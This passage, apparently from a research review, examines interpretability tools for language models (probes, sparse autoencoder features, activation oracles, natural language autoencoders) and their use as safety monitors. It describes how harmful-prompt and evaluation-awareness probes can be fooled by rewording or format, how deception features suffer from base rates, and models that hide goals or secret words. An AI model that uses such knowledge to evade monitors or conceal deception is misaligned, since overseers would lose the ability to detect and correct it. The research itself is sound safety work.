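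The speaker was easy to decode from the original wav2vec2, but leaving out the speaker increased the unexplained variance less than leaving out speech sounds or acoustics did. In the top layers of a version trained to recognise speakers, almost nothing except the speaker mattered, yet an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds there better than chance. In wav2vec2 and BERT, words contributed more than grammar, but grammar explained some variance that words did not. This is evidence against the idea that probes can decode grammar only because they recognise words.

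The two kinds of probe can disagree. For example, suppose an activation consists of 100 numbers with equal variance, and one of them has a fixed size and a sign that always matches a property. A decoding probe will identify the property correctly every time, but the property explains only 1% of the total variance.

A property that contributes little to an activation can still matter to the model, because a later layer may give that contribution a large weight. In one experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablating features that made up 5.7% of the activation's size changed more answers than ablating others that made up 13.9%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only statistical relationships, and that the ranking depends on how richly each set describes the input.

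### Text classifiers as a baseline

Input-only baselines are especially useful for safety probes, because harmful and harmless prompts often use different words. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate several collections of harmful prompts from ordinary instructions and questions. On new prompts from the same collections, accuracy was above 98%. They compared the probes with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts words or short phrases and calculates

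ln[P(harmful)/P(harmless)] + Σ n_w ln[P(w | harmful)/P(w | harmless)],

where n_w is the number of times that word or phrase w appears. A positive total means "harmful". The classifier has no access to the language model, but its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most combinations of collections.

The baseline shows that the probes could have relied on wording, and further experiments showed that they did. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8–37% of these edited prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the figure rose to 83–100%. The probes also misclassified 40–80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

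The probes also missed many harmful prompts from other collections. One probe on a model with 70 billion parameters was 99.4% accurate on familiar collections but detected only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in a new one. A company that had tested this probe only on familiar collections would have badly overestimated how well it worked as a monitor.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed highly predictive words. This confirms that the words mattered, but a probe with no information would score 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the probe ranks the malicious prompt below the harmless one in more than 90% of pairs. Removing the words must therefore have done more than take away evidence, perhaps by making malicious prompts look like the harmless prompts from training. The paper also uses a cleaner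 test, which compares prompts that share their vocabulary but differ in intent.

Word counts are a weak baseline for detecting deception because a lie need not contain any telltale words. *Caught in the Act* (2025) therefore compares linear probes on six models with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which read the arguments and rate how deceptive they are. *Telling FIBS* reports that such comparisons have given mixed results so far. It also mentions that probes were ineffective in a test on a model with a hidden goal.

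The choice of baseline determines what a comparison can show. If a word counter matches the probe, vocabulary is enough to explain the score. If GPT-4o matches it, a capable reader can recognise the deception from the text, perhaps by doing the same reasoning as the model under study. Either result may persuade a company not to use the probe. The baseline also needs all the text the model had processed when the researchers recorded the activation, including any part of the model's own answer. Otherwise the probe may score higher only because it had access to more of the text.

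### Separating a property from its format

A baseline can reveal a confound, but removing the confound requires different data. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 250 questions from each of three benchmarks to Qwen3-14B. One benchmark tested deductive reasoning, one inductive reasoning and one abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation for some observations. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

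The abductive questions had two answer options and the others had four, so the probe could have got two-thirds of the labels right from the number of options alone. It remained almost perfect without the abductive questions, but the other two benchmarks also differ in vocabulary and subject. Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so a probe that recognised only the benchmark would get the same score.

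Sahoo and colleagues then predicted each activation from its benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. Their conclusion that format explained the whole difference does not follow, because each benchmark corresponds to exactly one type of reasoning. The subtraction therefore removes nearly all of the average difference between the types, whatever caused it. If the averages along some direction were 5, 2 and −1, the subtraction would bring all three close to zero. A linear probe would then do no better than chance even if the model reasoned in three different ways.

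Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine information, and suggest subtracting only the effects of response length and the number of options. We cannot use their data to distinguish reasoning from format, just as we could not use data on the toy network to distinguish shape from colour if the two always agreed.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers usually look for it with a probe that separates benchmark questions from users' requests, but test prompts also tend to be longer and more structured, as *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) notes. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) matched the prompts' lengths and had a language model rewrite users' requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, so that context and format disagreed. The table gives the percentage of prompts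 that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmark questions and ordinary requests | Probe trained on all four types |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompts from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe evidently detects benchmark format rather than formal language, since rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. This is a problem for methods that rely on such probes. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, for example, generates seven versions of a test prompt and keeps the one that an existing probe rates as most like real use. If that probe mainly responds to format, the method may only remove formatting, and the model may still recognise the test.

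Devbunova interprets the second probe as evidence that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts it. But all the users' requests came from one dataset and all the tests from others, so the probe could still rely on differences in subject matter. The casual test prompts were opening lines from dialogues in a single benchmark. These lines by themselves give little sign of a test, so a perfect score on them suggests that the probe recognised the dataset.

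Pairs of prompts about the same task avoid this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 such pairs, matched in style, length and topic. In each pair, one prompt presents the task as a user's request and the other as a test. The pairs still differ in words that indicate a test, such as explicit references to a benchmark, and a text classifier could detect these too. A stricter test would use evaluation cues that share no vocabulary with the training pairs.

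### What a matching text classifier leaves open

A model may still use a property even if a text classifier predicts that property as well as the probe does. In the toy network, a program that looks at the picture and recognises squares would be right every time, just like a shape probe on unit A, which determines every output. The same kind of program could match a colour probe on unit B, which the network does not use at all, so the baseline gives the same result for both units.

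This has a general reason. A model computes its activation h from its input x, so h cannot contain information about a property y that x lacks:

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y),

where I is mutual information. The best possible input-only classifier will therefore always do at least as well as the best possible probe, whatever the model does with the property.

Evaluation awareness is a good example, because a model may recognise a test by its format. Devbunova cites a study in which models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of about 0.83, while people reached about 0.92, so the text contains many clues. If a model infers from a multiple-choice layout that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, a simple format detector might match a probe for that inference, even though the inference is real and the model uses it.

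A probe that beats a baseline is better evidence of computation in the network, but it doesn't show that the network learned that computation or uses it. Suppose a prompt has some property when exactly one of two words appears in it, and all four combinations are equally common. A classifier with one weight per word can get at most three of the four right. If a linear probe gets all four right, the network must have combined the two words nonlinearly. An untrained network with enough units may do this by accident, so the researcher also needs to probe an untrained network. Even if only the trained network combines the words, its later layers may not use the result.

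Comparing two accuracies can also hide information that the activations add. A probe and a text classifier may both be right on 90% of prompts but make their mistakes on different ones. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier method, conditional probing, that deals with this. The researcher trains one probe on the baseline's features and another on the same features together with the activations, and calculates

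gain = loss(text features) − loss(text features and activations).

A positive gain on new prompts means that the probe gets something from the activations that it could not get from the text features alone. This may be a property that the model computes and uses, or a by-product like the trace of the letter c. Prompts that the model answers incorrectly can help show whether a probe tracks the correct answer or the model's answer.

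## What do named features and translations of activations reveal?

To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a property and label examples of it. Other tools don't require this. Sparse autoencoders split an activation into parts that a person or a language model can name, and activation-to-text tools describe it in English. The results are easy to read, but a description can fit the prompt and still be wrong about what the model does with it.

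### How a feature gets its name

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates an activation h as a weighted sum of directions from a long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_k d_k + b.

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, and fᵢ measures how active it is. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations while keeping most fᵢ at zero. The autoencoder in *Decodability is Not Causality* has 16,384 features. Its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations, where 1 means the same direction, so the features miss part of what the activations contain.

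The features come without names. To name one, researchers usually run many texts through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. If they all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers name the feature after the bridge.

Such a name describes which inputs activate the feature, much as a neuron's tuning describes which stimuli it responds to. In the toy network, this procedure would name unit B "red", because B is +1 for the red items. The name would be accurate, although the output does not depend on B.

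An output-side description is based on what a feature does, such as which words become more likely when a researcher amplifies it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests how well descriptions capture both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output, and finds that combining input-side and output-side methods works best on both tests. The output-side descriptions were often more abstract. If passages about medicines activate a feature and amplifying it produces warnings, a full description needs to mention both.

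The difference matters when researchers use features to steer a model. They have typically chosen features by their input-side names, and in one earlier evaluation, simple methods such as prompting worked better than steering with SAE features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) finds that choosing better features closes most of this gap. A feature's influence on the output was a good guide to how well it would steer the model, whereas the inputs that activated it were a poor guide. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing features by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour also gives poor results. Ranking the brain areas MT and LIP by choice probability fails in a similar way.

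In *Decodability is Not Causality*, only 12 of the 100 features that aligned most closely with a truth probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating features that ranked highly on both measures changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for equally large sets that ranked highly only on probe alignment and 1% for random sets. Probe alignment was therefore a better guide than random choice to what the model used, but still a poor one. Ablating 16 features chosen by both their alignment and how active they were changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% when they were chosen by alignment alone.

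Researchers can partly predict a feature's effect before they intervene. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured how crowded each feature's neighbourhood is, using only the directions dᵢ. Crowding correlated with the amount of steering a feature needed, with a correlation as strong as −0.55 that weakened in later layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model also predict whether it will steer behaviour.

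### A feature that fires on deception

Suppose a feature named "deception" fires on 95% of deceptive replies and 2% of honest ones, and 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 replies, 100 are deceptive, and the feature fires on 95 of them. It also fires on 1,998 of the 99,900 honest replies. The feature therefore fires on 2,093 replies, of which 95, or about 4.5%, are deceptive.

Inferring from this active feature that the model is being deceptive is a reverse inference, and it depends on the prior just as Poldrack described for brain regions. The Bayes factor here is 47.5, about 20 times the value Poldrack found for language and Broca's area, but still too small to make up for the low prior.

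| Share of replies that are deceptive | Probability of deception when the feature fires | False alarms for each deceptive reply caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 210 |

Researchers often test features on equal numbers of deceptive and honest replies, and on such a test this feature would look almost perfect. But when only 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive, it would have to fire on about 1 in 1,050 honest replies, instead of 1 in 50, for half of the replies it flags to be deceptive. It could still be useful for screening, because a reviewer who read only the 2,093 flagged replies would find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones.

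The 2% is also an average over the honest replies the researcher tested. Suppose 5% of honest replies discuss lying, for example in a plot summary, and the feature fires on 40% of these and on no other honest replies. The average is still 2%. But among replies that discuss lying, the feature firing raises the odds of deception by a factor of only 95/40, or about 2.4. A company whose users mostly write fiction would get far more false alarms than the average suggests.

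### "Reasoning" features that track words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seem to represent reasoning. Researchers find such features by comparing activity on passages of reasoning with activity on other text. But passages of reasoning also tend to contain words such as "therefore" or "wait", so this comparison would also select a feature that just responds to those words.

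The first test inserts a few of the words associated with a feature into text that contains no reasoning. If the feature becomes active, those words alone are enough to activate it. For features that depend more on context, Ma and colleagues used a language model to look for two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activates the feature, and paraphrases that preserve the reasoning but make the feature inactive. They found both kinds and concluded that these features can reflect cues that accompany reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.

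They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. A sparse autoencoder pays a penalty for every active feature, so it favours patterns that it can capture with few of them. For example, suppose it minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_k),

where ĥ is the reconstruction, and the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. If the activation has a component of size a along one direction, the best value of f is a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. Let λ be 0.5. A cue word that always adds 1 along a single direction gets an active feature, with f = 0.75. Now suppose the reasoning adds 0.25 along each of 16 other directions. Its squared length is also 1, because 16 × 0.25² = 1, but every f is zero. The autoencoder keeps the cue and drops the reasoning.

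These results cover only the features researchers selected, so they do not rule out that the model is reasoning. A feature that responds to "wait" might contribute to reasoning, for instance by making the model check its previous step. Showing this would require intervening on the feature itself, because the tests only change the input and observe the feature.

### Tools that turn activations into text

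A feature's name is the same wherever the feature is active. Activation-to-text tools instead produce a new description or answer for each activation. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, usually those of another copy of the same model. In *Activation Oracles* by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), the question contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

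h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The scaling gives the inserted activation the same length as the oracle's own. The question might be "Is this a positive sentiment?"

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. An oracle can do well on each task by recovering what the text contains or suggests, without learning what the target model does with that information.

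Natural language autoencoders need no questions or answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of the target model, the verbaliser, to turn an activation into a text, and another, the reconstructor, to turn the text back into an activation. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

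The verbaliser and reconstructor are first trained on summaries of the text that produced each activation, which brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises the FVE to 0.6–0.8 by rewarding descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Training therefore first teaches the verbaliser to summarise the input, then rewards it for capturing what is in the activation, whether or not the model uses that information. The description may also omit a property that the model relies on if that property accounts for little of the variance.

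### Does the text convey more than the prompt?

A description of an activation is useful for monitoring if it contains something a reader could not work out from the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if it is accessible from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. Earlier work had tested activation-to-text tools on simple facts, such as a country's currency. Li and colleagues first ran an input-only baseline, in which they gave the prompt and the question to an ordinary copy of the model without any activations.

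| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to answer questions about activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, which inserts activations into an untrained model | 38% | 27% |
| Reader of the prompt alone | 64% | 68% |

On average, the reader did no better with the activations than without them. It could answer the questions without them because it was the same model as the target and knew the same facts. As with probes, when a baseline performs as well as the tool, it remains unclear whether the tool reads the target's knowledge.

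Li and colleagues next showed that activations contain enough information about the prompt to explain the tools' success. They trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from Llama's activations at layer 15 and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama. This copy answered 64% of questions correctly on average, compared with 61% for the trained tool using the same layer. The tool could therefore be recovering the prompt and answering from what it learned in its own training.

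To rule out this explanation, the researchers needed facts that only the target model had learned. They invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. They then took activations from prompts that contained a person's name but not the attributes. In the first version of the data, the attributes fitted the names, so a reader could often guess a person's country. The trained tool named the right country 72% of the time. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes between people. The score fell to 3%, and the tool's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the second target had learned. In the third version, the attributes were invented too, and the tools got none of the answers right.

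In the opposite test, the tool had learned about the invented people but the target hadn't. The tool still answered 12–45% of questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but the target's activations could not have contained the facts.

The zero in the third version is harder to interpret. The tool may be unable to produce an invented word it has never seen, even if it can read other information. Or the target may not represent a person's favourite food when it reads only the name. Karvonen and colleagues raise this second possibility in a partial reply. Their fine-tuned targets answered open-ended questions about the people with over 80% accuracy but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the knowledge may not be easy to read from activations.

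On a version of the shuffled data, oracles trained on all three tasks were right about 14% of the time for the open-weight models, compared with 5% for an untrained model. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they were right 35% of the time. Many attributes had only three to five instances among the 100 people, so a random pick would be right about 3–5% of the time. The oracles had not been trained on activations from the fine-tuned models. These results are good evidence that activation-to-text tools can convey some privileged information, though most of the answers were wrong.

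In a similar test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Methods that only prompt the model, such as asking it to continue a user's message that begins "The secret is", beat the oracle on one of three secret-keeping tasks.

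Researchers can also remove the prompt's contribution from the activation. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same harmless prompts through a model before and after training it on material such as risky financial advice, and gave the oracle only the difference between the activations. This difference reflects what the training changed. An auditing agent that used the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5, meaning it identified the subject of the training but not that anything was wrong with the model. Most of the models behaved normally on other subjects, so a higher score may have been impossible.

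Oracles also make many mistakes, and because their training does not teach them to express uncertainty, they often answer when they have little basis for doing so. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented details, vague answers and the recovery of input text as continuing problems. It proposes giving oracles activations from several layers and positions, and training them on text that the target model wrote. The choice of training activations can also cause problems. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares oracles trained on activations from an ordinary model with those trained on activations from models that hide a word, and describes blind spots for particular concepts.

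### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

Nobody knows exactly what an activation encodes, so researchers cannot check a description directly. Anthropic therefore counts a description as good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly.

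In the toy network, B encodes only colour and has no effect on the answer. Suppose a verbaliser writes "inclined to answer square" when B is +1 and "inclined to answer circle" when B is −1. A reconstructor can recover B perfectly from these texts, so the verbaliser gets the highest possible reward even though the texts are wrong about what B does.

Results from a real system partly support the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar autoencoder by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

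Natural language autoencoders often produce false claims about the input, which researchers can check against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often correct than specific details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records mentioned a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several token positions. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. During training, the reconstructions improved, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

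These checks cover only claims about the input, but researchers mainly want to know what the model is thinking. Claims about the model's thinking may be more or less accurate than claims about the input. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes judging each claim separately by whether it is true of the activation, but a claim that is true of the activation may not describe what later layers do.

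Interventions provide better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their tool to Claude Opus 4.6 just before it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, and the description mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Adding a direction associated with "mouse" might only make the word "mouse" more likely, so they ran another test in which the edited word was not part of the answer. They asked the model for an odd number but included instructions that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering accordingly produced odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did. The description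 had evidently captured something that affected the choice.

The evidence about evaluation awareness is more mixed. Descriptions mentioned a test more often for transcripts of evaluations than for real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote a scenario to be more realistic. Someone who read only the transcripts would probably notice the same differences, so these results don't show whether the descriptions reflect the model's belief or only the input. The researchers also steered the model's representation of being evaluated, and the descriptions changed as expected. This is stronger evidence that the descriptions track the model's internal state, because it doesn't rely on differences between prompts.

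A company should also consider the scoring rule when it reads such results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 descriptions from each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of them mentioned an evaluation. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false mention, the rule would flag 39% of transcripts in which the model suspected nothing. The actual error rate must have been much lower, since the rule flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, which shows that the topic of a conversation can still cause a false alarm.

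Several researchers have tried to make the descriptions more accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out that rewarding a single reconstruction discards information. Suppose one description implies that a number in the activation is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and another implies a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so both descriptions earn the same reward. Lek and colleagues instead trained the verbaliser with a model of all the activations that fit a description. This preserved the gains in useful information and limited the growth of invented claims.

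Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, test whether descriptions reveal what the model knows but does not state, when a hint has misled it, and when it has made something up without saying so. These questions are closer to what an auditor needs than questions about the prompt. Using activations from several layers and positions improved the results, as did measures to reduce false claims. Every score rose early in training, but further training could lower some of them, so better reconstruction does not reliably indicate a more useful description.

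### How Anthropic uses these tools

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on breaking networks into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had shifted towards work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that models do not express in their text and investigating why models misbehave.

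Tools that are informative but often wrong are well suited to investigations, because researchers can check a suggestion before they rely on it. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with answers in the original language.

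Monitoring is more demanding because a company may have to act on a warning before anyone can investigate it. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations, and notes that OpenAI, too, found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their general themes and being sceptical of individual claims, so a single alarming claim in a description would be weak grounds for action.

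## Can choice probability be applied to a language model?

Choice probability compares trials that share a stimulus but end in different choices. A language model can produce any number of such trials, because it often gives different answers to the same question. But its activations do not vary from run to run as the firing of a monkey's neurons does, and the method fails without that variation. No published study appears to have applied choice probability to a language model. The next three subsections therefore use the definition of the measure and the way these models generate text to work out what would happen, citing published results where they are relevant.

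### A model that answers "yes" 60% of the time

Suppose a model has to answer a question with "yes" or "no" as its first token. Its last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each token. If m is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", the probability of "yes" is

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−m/T]),

where T, the temperature, sets how random the answers are. With T = 1 and m = 0.405, p is 0.6. A random number generator then picks the answer.

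In 100 runs, the model outputs "yes" about 60 times and "no" about 40 times. A unit with an activation of 2.7 on one run has the same activation on all of them. All 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a "yes" run and a "no" run are therefore ties, so the unit's choice probability is exactly 0.5. The same is true of every unit in the network, including those that determine m. No probe can predict the answer to this prompt better than always guessing "yes", which is right 60% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't help, because the model then always outputs "yes" and there are no runs with the other answer to compare.

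In the standard model of a simple decision, the weighted sum that determines an animal's choice varies because the activity of its neurons varies. In a language model with T = 1, sampling has the same effect as adding a random number ε to m and answering "yes" if the total is positive. Only ε varies, and it is added after the last layer, so the formula for choice correlation gives zero divided by zero.

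In *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024) distinguish external noise, which reaches the brain through the stimulus, from internal neural variability. When Britten and colleagues showed monkeys the same dots on every trial, they removed the external noise but kept the internal variability. A language model given the same prompt again has neither. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers regenerated 576 responses from the original prompts. All 576 matched the originals, and the activations had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the first recording. Rounding can cause tiny differences between runs, for example when a server processes prompts in batches of different sizes, but these are no substitute for neural variability.

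A probe can still predict a model's decisions across different prompts. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Before any reasoning is written, the activation is identical on every run of a prompt, so the probe can only detect which prompts tend to lead to a tool call. Pooling prompts therefore reintroduces differences between stimuli, a confound that choice probability excludes by keeping the stimulus fixed. They also steered the models along the decision direction, which flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. This steering result is better evidence than the probe's accuracy that the direction affects the decision.

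Some papers on language models use the term "choice probability" for something else. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it means the probability the model assigns to each option, which is p in the formula above.

### Four ways to make activations vary

To calculate choice probability, a researcher needs another source of variation. Each of the four candidates changes what "the same stimulus" means.

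| Source of variation | What stays the same | Confound that returns |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled reasoning before the answer | The question | The reasoning is part of the input by the time the model answers |
| Paraphrases | The meaning | Wording affects both the activations and the answer |
| Injected noise | The text | The model may react to the noise itself |
| Separately trained copies | The text, but not the network | Copies differ in ability, and their units do not correspond |

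Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. With random sampling, the reasoning differs between runs, and so do the activations from which the model produces its answer. This resembles neural variability, but all the variation comes from the written reasoning, which the model takes as input and anyone can read. If the researcher fixes both the question and the reasoning, the activations are identical again and every choice probability returns to 0.5. Suppose the word "however" appears in 45 of the 60 runs that end in "yes" and in 10 of the 40 that end in "no". A unit that only detects this word has a choice probability of 0.75, whether or not the unit affects the answer.

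The natural control is a baseline that predicts the answer from the text alone, including the reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash predicts another model's answer from part of its written reasoning, with instructions not to solve the question itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures the effect of the text directly. The researchers took reasoning that a model had written after a misleading hint, copied its first few sentences into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations to see how the answers changed. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) addresses a different confound, the difficulty of the problem. Its probes use the first few tokens of reasoning to predict whether a model will solve a problem. Hard problems could produce both distinctive activations and more failures, so the researchers balanced their data for difficulty.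 Comparing several runs on one problem would remove differences in difficulty, but the text would still differ between runs.

Paraphrasing a question varies the activations while keeping the meaning roughly constant, but the wording can itself change the answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on causal questions in five wordings, one of them Chinese, and the model's accuracy ranged from 53% to 71%. A probe trained on one wording averaged 67% accuracy on the others, where chance is 50%. Paraphrasing therefore does more than add a little noise to a fixed pattern. If passive sentences made "no" more likely, for example, a unit that responds to passive sentences could predict the answer for that reason alone.

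Injected noise is the closest substitute for neural variability, because the text stays exactly the same. If the researcher adds a little independent noise with equal variance to every unit in a layer, there are no noise correlations in that layer. A unit's correlation with m is then

Cₖ = wₖ / √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²),

so a unit with a reading weight of zero no longer correlates with the decision. This solves the main problem with choice probability in the brain, but it is an intervention and a slow way to measure weights. In a layer of 4,096 units with equal weights, each correlation would be 1/64, or about 0.016. Even if this noise alone decided the answers, each choice probability would be only 0.507. Reducing the standard error to half the difference from 0.5 would take about 28,000 runs. The model's preference for "yes" hardly matters here, since the correction that *A note on choice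 and detect probabilities* (2015) derives for such a preference is less than 1% at 60%.

The noise may also affect the model in ways that ordinary variation would not. Noise with a standard deviation of σ in each of 4,096 units moves the whole activation by about 64σ, possibly to a value that no text would produce. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models can tell when researchers have disturbed their activations on a sentence. An answer may therefore change because the model responds to the noise itself, as it would to a stimulus.

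Separately trained copies of a model can give different answers to the same prompt without any noise. But the copies are like different animals, and unit 12 in one may not do the same job as unit 12 in another. A copy of the toy network could store colour in A and shape in B and still give exactly the same outputs. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the components carrying out a network's algorithm can change while the algorithm stays much the same. A researcher could compare probe scores instead of units, but a better-trained copy may encode a property more clearly and also answer more accurately, even if it doesn't use that property to answer.

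### What is easier than in a brain

A language model is in some respects a much better subject than a monkey. A layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs, and a researcher can measure the covariance of every pair because every unit is available on every run. But the covariances depend on what varies between runs. Paraphrases and sampled reasoning will produce different sets, and neither is the natural counterpart of noise correlation.

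The researcher can also observe m, whereas neuroscientists see only the animal's choice, so the researcher can calculate choice correlation directly and ignore the random sampling. Suppose m has a standard deviation of 1 across paraphrases, and a unit has a correlation of 0.4 with it. If the sampled answers followed m exactly, the unit's choice probability would be about 0.68. At T = 1, however, ε has a standard deviation of 1.8, which reduces the correlation to about 0.19 and the choice probability to about 0.59.

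Most importantly, the researcher can calculate the network's reading weights. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, defines them as the gradient of the margin between two answers:

wₖ = ∂m/∂hₖ.

This is the rate at which m changes when unit k changes and the rest of the layer stays the same. One backward pass gives these weights for a whole layer. In the example with 100 neurons, choice probability could hardly distinguish a neuron that the brain read from one it did not, but the gradients of two such units in a network would differ clearly. Neuroscientists wanted to use choice probability to infer reading weights, so a researcher who already has the weights has little need for it.

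The gradient describes only small changes around one activation. The toy network's output is the sign of A, which stays the same when A falls from 1 to 0.9, so the gradient of the output is zero even though flipping A changes every answer. Reading weights can also differ from prompt to prompt. Shu made the same edit to the relations between entities in Qwen2.5 under two ways of presenting the question, with the same two answer words. On average, the edit raised the margin under one presentation and lowered it under the other. Pooling paraphrases in one calculation treats the weights as constant, and would average opposite effects like these towards zero.

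A unit's reading weight depends on the decision as well as the input. In an image model, Shu made 384 units respond 10% less to a change of background. This strengthened the background's average effect on the margin between one pair of classes and weakened its effect on the margin between another pair. A second group of units showed the opposite pattern.

### When the model gets the answer wrong

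Researchers can also compare prompts that a model answers correctly with prompts it answers incorrectly, and check whether the activations contain the correct answer in both cases. This does not require repeated runs with the same stimulus. Neuroscientists have long made this kind of comparison. *A continuum of invariant sensory and behavioral-context perceptual coding* reports that neurons in a monkey's secondary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, carried less information about the first stimulus on error trials than on correct ones. In the fMRI study of shape categories, decoding from the LOC succeeded only when people answered correctly.

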